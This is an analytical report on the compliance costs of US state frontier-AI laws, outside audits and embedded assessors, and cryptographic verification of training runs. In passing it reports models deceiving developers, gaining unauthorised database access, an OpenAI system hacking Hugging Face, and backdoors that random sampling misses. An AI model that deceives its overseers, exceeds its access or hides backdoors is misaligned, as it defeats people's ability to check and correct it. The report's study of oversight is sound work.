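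California's longer deadline also loses most of its value for a developer that must report to New York. New York's office may pass incident reports to other government bodies, so California could learn of an incident before the developer reports it there. In practice, the developer would probably notify all three states within 72 hours and send corrections later, which the laws allow. Illinois has the same deadline as New York, so its notices add very little cost once the standby system exists.

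A company that already has such a system would pay much less. California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger requires someone to be reachable, and the EU's shortest deadline is two days. But recognising an immediate threat to life is easier than deciding over a weekend whether a model's deception "materially increased" catastrophic risk. If the existing standby staff could make both judgements, New York's law would add only 160 hours of work, or $24,000.

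The three laws' requirements appear compatible. The greater risk is that they will diverge. Cooley notes that New York's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation, a power that California's law doesn't give the agency that administers it.

New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. If each state's office cost $3 million a year and six companies split the cost equally, the reference developer would pay a total of $1 million a year, more than twice its staff costs for all three laws. The real budgets could be larger. A proposed California board on AI products for children would have cost $7.5 million to $15 million a year, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Law and AI.

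### What California still has to decide

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. Developers choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. California still has important choices to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed developers' frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

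The level of detail officials expect could change the cost more than anything in the budget above. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* found that California's law doesn't explicitly require any particular test. If officials accept a general description of a developer's methods, compliance will remain mostly paperwork. If they expect measurements for every serious risk, some developers will need to run more tests, which could cost millions of dollars in compute.

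Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They mention models that gained unauthorised access to external databases. Such an event might not meet the law's definition if nobody was hurt and the model hadn't deceived its developer. A broader definition would give the state more information but would also require more investigations and notices. California's Office of Emergency Services is due to begin publishing anonymised summaries of incidents by January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The summaries should give a better idea of how often developers have to report.

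John Bailey's assessment in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) is fairly favourable. He calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Rinehart, at the same think tank, had warned that the RAISE Act risked becoming a bureaucratic burden. The two views are compatible because, between the two publications, New York removed the audits and the limit on releases from the Act.

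### One federal standard or several state laws

Supporters of a single federal standard worry more about what the other 47 states might do than about three similar laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) already describes an "emerging patchwork". State legislatures introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed almost 150, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), though probably few of them concerned frontier models. Patrick McLaughlin, an economist interviewed for the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), compares the problem to the many tolls that ships once paid on the Rhine.

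The comparison applies more to the fees than to the paperwork. If the other 47 states copied the existing laws and each added $30,000 of staff time, as Illinois does in the budget, the reference developer would pay another $1.4 million a year. If each added as much as New York, it would pay $7.6 million, still less than the cost of a 1% slowdown in its main run. But if all 50 states charged $500,000 a year for administration, the fees would total $25 million, whereas a developer would pay a single federal office only once.

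Another risk is that one state adopts a much stricter rule. New York's original RAISE Act would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, which could have delayed a product. A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for one state, so that state's rule could affect users everywhere, including in states whose voters had rejected it.

Defenders of the state laws reply that the patchwork has hardly appeared. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they have effectively created a national standard. Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common version everywhere, as many companies did with the EU's privacy rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also reports signs of agreement on published safety frameworks, including in Michigan and Massachusetts bills.

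No equivalent federal law exists. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump threatened to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. Blocking the state laws without replacing them would save developers money, but it would also end the disclosures they require.

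Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states' laws let developers meet certain state duties by following equivalent federal rules. New York's provision covers only incident reports, and developers must still send the state copies. The Illinois bill would have accepted federal rules in place of the whole act, but only if they also required independent audits. A federal law without an audit requirement might therefore not replace the Illinois law unless Congress expressly overrode it.

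A federal standard would not necessarily be cheaper either. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override other state law. According to Dunne, it would also require independent assessments by organisations that the federal government licenses. If a federal law kept the 72-hour deadline, the reference developer would still need its standby staff and would save only about 360 hours of duplicate work, or $54,000, plus any reduction in fees. A single standard would therefore save little on the three existing state laws, and the strongest argument for it is protection against future ones.

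### Which compliance work AI could do

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI will make compliance cheaper. They expect AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer) to test models, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators. Some frontier developers already use one model to search for flaws in another. O'Keefe and Frazier generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, but agree that falling compliance costs would ease the trade-off between safety and innovation.

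They identify three kinds of work that automation would not make much cheaper. An AI agent can't physically guard a data centre. Some tasks by their nature need people, such as tests in which human experts try to misuse a model. Automation also can't shorten a waiting period fixed by law, such as a required six-month wait before a developer distributes a model.

The budget for the three state laws includes 1,560 hours for writing frameworks, release reports, summaries and ownership statements. If AI did 80% of that work, the developer would save about $187,000 a year. It would still have to pay the state fees, and it would probably still want people on standby for incidents. Software can monitor the logs, but the company is responsible for what it tells the state. It must also report incidents in which a model deceives its developer, and if it relied on the same model to detect and describe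 such an incident, it would have little assurance that the report was complete.

Automation saves a company of this size little because the paperwork was already cheap. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that the average US firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. The 2,970 hours in the budget equal about one and a half full-time employees, or less than 0.1% of the staff of a company with 2,000 people. Automation would matter more for expert testing, which a large company can afford but a start-up might not.

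O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which a law takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. In their example, a duty to check whether a model could help someone make a pathogen would begin when a tool could do the check for at most $10,000 per model, with error rates of 1% or less. This would cap the cost for every company, whereas a compute threshold only exempts smaller ones. They acknowledge that officials would find it hard to measure the savings, and that dangerous models might arrive before the tools to check them. A trigger is therefore a poor fit for incident notices, which are most useful when a new risk first appears and cost a large developer little.

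## Outside auditors and the time they add before a release

A developer can write most of the reports that the state laws require while it finishes a model. An outside audit is more likely to delay a release, because the auditors need a nearly finished model to test and managers may have to wait for the results. For a frontier developer, a few days of delay can cost more than a year of auditors' fees, depending on the order of the work before the release and how much money the developer loses each day it waits.

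### How to estimate the delay

An audit delays a release only if nothing else would have held the release back for as long. Project planners check this by finding the critical path. They list the steps before the release, mark which ones can run in parallel, and add up the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. The delay is the number of days the audit adds to that chain:

> **Days of delay** = longest chain with the audit − longest chain without it

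Suppose a developer can release a model 60 days after its main training run ends.

| Step | Days | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Further training, to produce a release candidate | 1–30 | Main training run |
| Preparing servers for customers | 1–45 | Main training run |
| Internal safety tests | 31–50 | Release candidate |
| Pricing and product documents | 31–45 | Release candidate |
| Final fixes and approval | 51–60 | Internal safety tests |

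The longest sequence of steps takes 60 days, with 30 for further training, 20 for safety tests and 10 for fixes and approval. The servers are ready on day 45, so preparing them could take 15 days longer without delaying the release.

In this example, a 20-day audit of the release candidate must also finish before the final fixes and approval. If the auditors get access at the end of day 30, they work alongside the internal testers and finish on day 50, so the model still comes out on day 60. If lawyers spend five more days negotiating a confidentiality agreement, the audit ends on day 55 and the release moves to day 65. If the developer lets the auditors in only after its own tests, the audit ends on day 70 and the release moves to day 80.

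The auditors do the same work for the same fee in each case. An estimate that counts a 20-day audit as a 20-day delay assumes the worst possible order of work, and the developer largely controls that order. Other work may also finish later than the audit. If the servers weren't ready until day 65, an audit that ended on day 55 would not delay the release.

Estimates based on average durations can understate the delay. Suppose the schedule allows 20 days for an audit that is equally likely to take 15 days or 25, and the auditors start on time. The average audit takes 20 days, which fits the schedule exactly. But a 25-day audit delays the release by five days and a 15-day audit doesn't bring it forward, so the average delay is 2.5 days.

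A developer can reduce the risk of delay by giving the auditors earlier versions of the model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers of its o3 model early checkpoints (copies saved during development) as well as the final launch candidates. If the auditors in the example could do 15 days of their work on checkpoints, they would need only five days with the release candidate and could overrun by 15 days without delaying the release. They might have to repeat some of the early work if the model changed a lot.

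### How long outside testing takes

Published durations suggest that 20 days is a reasonable assumption for a focused audit. According to updates listed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Reviewing a document can be quicker. METR published *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on March 12, nine days after receiving the version of the report it assessed.

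Other tests take much longer but delay a release by far less than their full length. According to OpenAI's GPT-4o system card, more than 100 outside testers worked on the model from early March to late June 2024, about 16 weeks. They tried successive versions as training and safety work continued, and OpenAI launched the model in May, before they had finished.

Much of METR's recent work isn't tied to a release. In May, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, when the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6, was already on sale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whole companies, including their most capable internal models, and METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically. Neither the review nor the report could have delayed a launch on its own, though a bad result might have affected the next launch.

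Less is public about government testing. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI so that officials could understand the models' security implications before release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). No agency appears to have published how many days its tests take. Nolan (2026) reported in August that the White House had also kept its framework for evaluating models private, which smaller developers dislike. This secrecy could itself add days before a release, because a company that doesn't know what the testers will ask for can't easily schedule their work in parallel with its own.

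### The cost of a day

While a finished model waits for an audit or a report, the reference developer can use its chips to serve customers with older models, run experiments or start the next training run. An audit that paused the main training run would waste at most $11.1 million of compute a day, and less if other jobs could use the chips. A duty would waste the developer's full compute spending, about $27 million a day, only if it stopped all training, research and customer service.

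Lost revenue is a better measure of the cost of delay for a finished model. The reference developer takes in about $18 billion a year, or $49 million a day, but most of that continues during the delay because customers keep paying for existing models. The developer loses only the revenue the new model would have added. That is about $10 million a day if the model would have raised revenue by 20%, or about $2.5 million a day if it would have raised revenue by 5%.

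The cost of idle chips shouldn't be added to these figures. The developer pays rent on the chips reserved for the new model whether or not it releases the model, so adding that rent to the lost sales would count the same loss twice. The loss is smaller if the developer uses the chips for other work before the release. Half of the reference developer's compute serves customers, so $3.6 billion of extra sales would need about $1 billion of chips a year, or $2.7 million a day. If research on those chips were worth their rent, the net loss would be about $7 million a day instead of $10 million.

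A company that already sells all its capacity may lose even less. It can't serve many more customers until it gets more chips, so the new model would raise revenue only through higher prices or more work per chip.

The cost of losing customers to a competitor is harder to estimate because it would be zero in most years and occasionally very large. Suppose a rival launches during a 20-day delay and wins customers worth 2% of the reference developer's annual revenue, who stay away for a year. The developer would lose $360 million. If the delay raises the chance of this loss by 25 percentage points, the expected loss is $90 million, or $4.5 million per day of delay.

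The cost of a delay also depends on whether competitors have to wait. If a law makes every frontier developer wait 20 days, each loses some early sales but none falls behind the others. A developer that waits alone, or whose foreign competitors don't have to wait, can fall behind. Multiplying one company's estimate of its own loss by the number of companies therefore doesn't give the cost to the industry, because some of what one company loses goes to its competitors.

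Delay becomes the largest cost of outside testing only if the audit is part of the longest chain of tasks before release, the new model would bring in substantial extra revenue, and customers don't make up the lost purchases later. The loss is greater if a competitor is ready to launch. If the audit can run alongside the developer's own tests, delay adds no cost, and the developer pays only for fees, staff and chips.

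### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

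OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing well), using saved versions of the model and records of what it did. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
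- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the work starts in early December and that both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. If he is right, most of its cost belongs in the baseline, because OpenAI would be paying for help with its research rather than for outside scrutiny.

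None of these organisations has published a price for its work, but the staffing allows a rough estimate. The table assumes $3,000 a day, the rate The Future Society assumed for outside experts in its EU estimate.

| Work | Outside staff | Length | Cost at $3,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring | 1 | 3 weeks | $45,000 |
| METR and Redwood Research's test of OpenAI's monitoring | 2 | 3 weeks | $90,000 |
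| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | $1.5 million |
| METR's team at Anthropic, if it stays full time for a year | 6 | 1 year | $4.5 million |

Developers may pay much less than this. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free access to their models, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce isn't taking money for its pilot either, but OpenAI will pay for the computing and provide devices and a workspace. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said that it offered to pay all its outside assessors in money or model credits, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results.

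A fee of zero doesn't show what audits would cost developers if the law required them, because someone still has to pay the evaluators' salaries. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. Philanthropy can support a few evaluators at a few companies, but if every frontier developer needed an annual audit, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports Illinois will require, the auditors would probably have to charge.

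### The developer's own effort

The developer also has to help the assessors. For a 2025 review by METR, Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. For the review of its sabotage report in March 2026, the company answered more than two dozen questions from METR and shared a draft of its own internal review. At four hours per answer, 25 questions would take 100 hours and cost $15,000. That is a small cost unless the only people who know the answers are also needed to finish the next model.

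An embedded team can look up many answers itself but needs accounts, training and supervision. If helping six assessors took the time of three full-time employees, it would cost the reference developer $900,000 a year. The largest expense could be compute, at $8.8 million a year for an allowance of 500 chips at $2 an hour each. Adding $4.5 million for the assessors themselves brings the total to about $14 million a year, or 0.14% of the reference developer's compute spending. A delay of a day and a half, at $10 million a day, would cost more than that total.

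Giving outside assessors narrower access saves less than it might seem to, because they then have to spend more time making requests. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If an audit is on the longest chain of tasks before a release, two such requests that each take three days to settle could add almost a week. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside assessors employee-level access. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of that, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The researchers' main concern is what the assessors might miss.

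### Redaction and leaks

Before an assessor publishes a report, the developer's staff must read it and decide what is too sensitive to publish. This takes expert time and can delay the report, but it doesn't delay the model's release unless a law requires the report to be published first.

The 2026 agreements give the developers less control over what assessors publish. OpenAI's 2025 contracts required assessors to get its written approval before publishing. Apollo Research says OpenAI may now ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This adds work for OpenAI, which has to check each statement before confirming it. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only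 internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete findings.

Redactions can be extensive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. The right to redact reduces the developer's risk from leaks through the report, but readers have to trust the assessor's judgement on points they can't check.

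Redaction can't prevent a leak from the assessor's own computers. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The embedded teams reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and equipment, but that arrangement is harder to extend to many evaluators.

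### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

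A company could therefore meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. None of the dates is tied to the release of a model, so the accord does not directly delay releases. It also adds little in fees for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had assessors on site or under contract when the companies agreed on the dates. A company without such arrangements would have more to do.

The deadline could still cause delay indirectly by creating a rush for auditors. If each of the six companies wanted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people who understand frontier models and have no disqualifying financial ties to the companies. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. California has passed a law that will bar anyone outside a state registry from selling AI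 audits, according to the Transparency Coalition. Rules like these make audits more trustworthy but reduce the number of available auditors. In the 60-day example, a developer that had to wait five days for an auditor would release five days late, even if the audit took no longer than planned.

### Delay caused by what a test finds

An audit can delay a release because the developer has to wait for the result or fix a problem the auditors find. An estimate should count these delays separately. If auditors take five days longer than the internal testers and find nothing, the audit requirement has caused a five-day delay. If they instead find a dangerous flaw that takes 30 days to fix, the flaw has caused the additional 30 days.

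OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was a delay of the latter kind. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. If the reference developer lost 30 days in this way, at $10 million a day, the cost would be $300 million, about 20 times the yearly cost of the embedded team. But OpenAI's own tests found the problem, so the episode doesn't show what an outside audit or a disclosure law costs. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

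It is less clear how to count the delay when only a required test would have found the flaw. The company wouldn't have lost the 30 days without the requirement, so a strict comparison with the baseline would include them. But counting them while leaving out what the company and the public gained from fixing the flaw would be misleading. The simplest solution is to report the days on a separate line, next to the benefit. If the company had found the flaw after release, it might also have had to withdraw the model, which could cost more than the delay.

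Unlike a delay to fix a real problem, a delay caused by a false alarm has no benefit. If 5% of audits raise a false alarm that takes 30 days to resolve, the average delay is 1.5 days per audit, which costs $15 million at $10 million a day. An auditor who charges less but makes more mistakes could easily cost the developer more overall.

OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix any problems they find before they publish, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delays the public report but not necessarily the model, which could already be in use.

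### Continuous access or one-off audits

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version just before release is too late. Apollo points to an incident in which an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and others depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it sells monitoring software and is becoming an embedded evaluator, but its argument about timing is still valid.

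Continuous access costs more in fees and chips than separate audits. The table compares a year of continuous access with three 20-day audits, using the same prices and a team of six for both.

| | Three one-off audits | One year of continuous access |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | $0.8 million | $4.5 million |
| Developer's staff | $0.2 million | $0.9 million |
| 500 chips for testing | $1.4 million | $8.8 million |
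| **Total before any delay** | **$2.4 million** | **$14.2 million** |

The difference is about $12 million. Continuous access would pay for itself if it saved a little over one day a year across all three releases at $10 million per day of delay, or almost five days at $2.5 million. If each one-off audit began five days late, as in the second version of the 60-day example, the three releases would be delayed by a total of 15 days, costing about $150 million at $10 million per day.

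Embedded assessors save time because they already have accounts, know the systems and have tested earlier versions. They may still need a few days with the release candidate, since late changes can alter a model's behaviour. The saving disappears if the developer would have given one-off auditors access on time. A well-organised company with few releases could reasonably prefer separate audits on cost alone. If it chose continuous access instead, the reason would be what assessors might find between releases.

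## Proving what a training run did

An outside assessor can question a developer's staff and read its logs, but the developer wrote those logs. Researchers mostly propose to check that the declared computation took place by having the developer record the state of its model during training. A checker then repeats a random sample of the work and compares the results with the record. Repeating the sample can cost well under 1% of what the run cost. Recording the whole run in a form that someone else can repeat usually costs more.

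### Saving, committing and re-running

Yonadav Shavit proposed an early scheme for verifying training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the model held in their memory, and the developer would keep enough information about each run to show inspectors how it had produced that model. Shavit considered purely cryptographic proofs too slow, and *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) quotes his view that such techniques "cannot efficiently execute computationally intensive programs" such as long sequences of training updates.

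Training proceeds in steps, with one batch of data and one adjustment of the parameters in each. The state after a step consists of the parameters and the optimiser's records, which are running averages that affect the next adjustment. A check has four stages:

1. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to the starting parameters, the data and the training procedure.
2. During training, it saves the model's state at intervals and publishes a commitment to each one.
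3. After training, the checker picks some steps at random.
4. For each of these steps, the checker confirms that the saved state and data match the commitments, runs the step again and compares the result with the next committed state.

A commitment is a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes long, that a hash function calculates from the data. Changing any of the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same fingerprint. For a large dataset, the developer can build a Merkle tree by hashing each piece, then hashing the fingerprints in pairs until one remains. To show that one document belongs to a committed set of a billion, the developer needs to reveal only about 30 fingerprints, which total less than a kilobyte.

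The developer has to publish its commitments before it learns which steps the checker will choose. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prefer to start checking only after training ends, because earlier checks could reveal which parts of the run a checker tends to look at. A developer that skipped some of the work can't simply invent a convincing history, because at least one committed state won't follow from the one before.

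### Why a small sample can be enough

Suppose the checker repeats a fraction *f* of the steps, chosen at random. One false step escapes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* false steps all escape with probability of about (1 − *f*)^*n*. Therefore:

> **Chance of catching at least one false step** = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 300 steps are false and the checker repeats a random 1% of all steps, it has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one false step.

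If the reference developer's $1 billion run has 100,000 steps, each step costs $10,000, and repeating 1% of them on equally efficient chips costs $10 million. If at least 1% of the steps are false, a checker can repeat just 300 steps chosen at random, for $3 million, and have a 95% chance of catching the cheating. The number of checks needed depends on the share of steps that are false and hardly at all on the length of the run, so in a run with a million steps, 300 checks would be 0.03% of the work.

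This is useful for compute thresholds, because a developer can't hide much computation in a few steps. If it falsified 10% of the steps, 29 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching it and would cost $290,000.

Sampling works much less well against a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes a model misbehave. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few data points can be enough to insert one. If they are all in a single training step, a 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including that step, and a checker who wants 95% confidence has to repeat 95% of the run.

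A checker who knows what kind of cheating to look for can do better than choosing parts of a run to check at random. Jin and colleagues divide a run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps, and calculate detection rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. If the developer skips a quarter of the steps, checking 5% of the blocks catches this 87% of the time. If the developer poisons 10% of the data, checking 20% of all blocks at random catches it only 36% of the time, but checking 10% of the blocks where data enters the model catches it 98% of the time. Tampering with a tenth of the parameters in one step is harder to find, and even checking half of all blocks catches it only 50% of the time.

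### How often to save the model

The developer doesn't know which steps the checker will choose, so it has to prepare all of them for checking. Sampling therefore doesn't reduce the cost of hashing and storage.

The parameters of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model take up about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit format. A full saved state, which also includes the optimiser's records, might need 12 bytes per parameter, or 4.9 terabytes. Saving fewer states reduces storage, but the checker must then repeat the whole interval between two saved states. If a run is divided into 1,000 intervals of 100 steps, a developer that wants to falsify 1,000 steps can put them all in ten intervals, so the checker has only ten false intervals to find.

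The table shows the trade-off for a 100,000-step run of a model this size. It assumes storage at $100 a terabyte, $10,000 per repeated step, and a 95% chance of catching false steps that make up 1% of the run.

| State saved | Storage | Storage cost | Share of run repeated | Cost of repeating it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 486,000 TB | $49 million | 0.3% | $3 million | $52 million |
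| Every 10 steps | 48,600 TB | $5 million | 3% | $30 million | $34 million |
| Every 100 steps | 4,860 TB | $0.5 million | 26% | $259 million | $259 million |

Saving too rarely costs more here than saving too often. If a rerun gives exactly the same numbers, the developer can reduce the total further by committing to every state but keeping only every tenth. It can then rebuild any missing state from the last one saved. Checking 300 single steps this way means running about 1,650 steps, which costs about $17 million and brings the total to $21 million.

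*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite choice, using more computation to reduce storage and data transfer. These matter more in the small jobs it studied, in which a customer pays another company to adapt an existing model. Saving evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage by a factor of 1,996. The system added 14.3% to the computation, mostly because a committee of checkers repeats parts of the job. On the $1 billion run, that would cost $143 million, far more than the storage would.

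### Getting a rerun to match

A training run and its rerun may give different results even if both are done honestly. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of an addition can change the answer. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A chip that splits a long sum among thousands of small processors may combine the parts in a different order each time. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) therefore warns that comparing outputs isn't enough, because even a correct computation may not match its rerun bit for bit.

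The developer can avoid this by using software that always adds in the same order. Early versions for inference were slow. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explained why identical requests can produce different answers. Soon after, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an overhead of 61.5% for the lab's software and 34.35% for LMSYS's own. The Chinese developer DeepSeek now uses reproducible software for training and inference, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as "minimal".

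Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% for training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 chips. Each 1% of the reference developer's run costs $10 million, so an overhead of 5%, near the middle of that range, would cost $50 million.

Much of this cost may belong in the baseline, however, because developers have other reasons to incur it. DeepSeek wanted reproducible software to find faults and keep its training stable. Google's reason comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then learns from them, often with separate software for each task. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* that small numerical differences between the two programs can destabilise training. A developer that has already paid to remove these differences would need to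 spend less on verification, though an outsider may need more evidence than agreement between two of the company's own programs.

The checker also needs the same model of chip as the developer used. In tests of inference, *EigenAI* (2026) found that reruns always matched between two H100 machines, even with different batch sizes, but never between an A100 and an H100. With detailed enough records, the developer may not need slower settings. For inference on Nvidia chips, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports exact reruns from records that include the chip model, parameters, software versions and how the work was divided among chips. The method doesn't work with operations that add numbers in an order that varies from run to run.

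Making training reproduce exactly on any hardware costs far more. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone could repeat any step on a graphics card, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get an identical result. They published all the training data, a fingerprint (hash) of every step and a saved state every 100 steps. On their 48 H100s, training was about 5.2 times slower than with standard optimised software. Hashing added another six seconds per step, making training about 6.7 times slower overall. With that slowdown, the reference developer's run would cost an extra $5.7 billion.

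Gensyn expects hashing on the chips themselves to eliminate nearly all of the hashing delay, but most of the slowdown comes from making different kinds of hardware round the same way. In return, checking is cheap, since a step that took the 48 chips about 28 seconds should take roughly 22 minutes to repeat on a single H100 and cost less than a dollar at $2 an hour. Matching the rounding across hardware makes sense for a small public model that volunteers will check, but a regulator inspecting a frontier developer could rent the same type of chip instead.

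The alternative is to let the developer use its normal software and accept small differences between reruns. Su and colleagues measured how much honest reruns differed across ten types of graphics chip, then set a limit on the difference in gradients, the calculated adjustments to a model's parameters. With fixed training settings, fewer than 0.5% of honest results exceeded the limit. Even so, if 0.5% of honest intervals failed, a checker who examined 300 of them would have a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

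A tolerance also gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat. Jin and colleagues found that successful tampering with a model's parameters required changes far larger than ordinary rounding differences. But for inference in a common 16-bit format, some harmful changes were small enough to pass as rounding, so they recommend at least 32-bit precision. That could be costly for a developer that chose the 16-bit format for speed.

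Exact matching can also raise false alarms, because a chip sometimes makes an error without reporting a fault. An honest developer would then commit to a result that no rerun could reproduce. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing such errors from deliberate cheating as an unsolved problem.

### What AFTUNE measured

Jin and colleagues built a system called AFTUNE that lets a customer check fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on the customer's data. AFTUNE saves and hashes the values that enter and leave each block of layers and training steps. The checks run in a protected part of an ordinary processor, so the customer never sees the model's parameters.

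AFTUNE was tested on two language models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, using 2,048 examples from a collection of mental-health conversations. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest blocks tested.

| Model and block size | Training time | Added time | Data stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, no recording | 62.8 s | | |
| 2 layers × 4 steps | 85.7 s | 36% | 201 GB |
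| 4 layers × 16 steps | 74.0 s | 18% | 131 GB |
| 14 billion parameters, no recording | 114.9 s | | |
| 2 layers × 4 steps | 146.6 s | 28% | 304 GB |
| 4 layers × 16 steps | 128.1 s | 11% | 179 GB |

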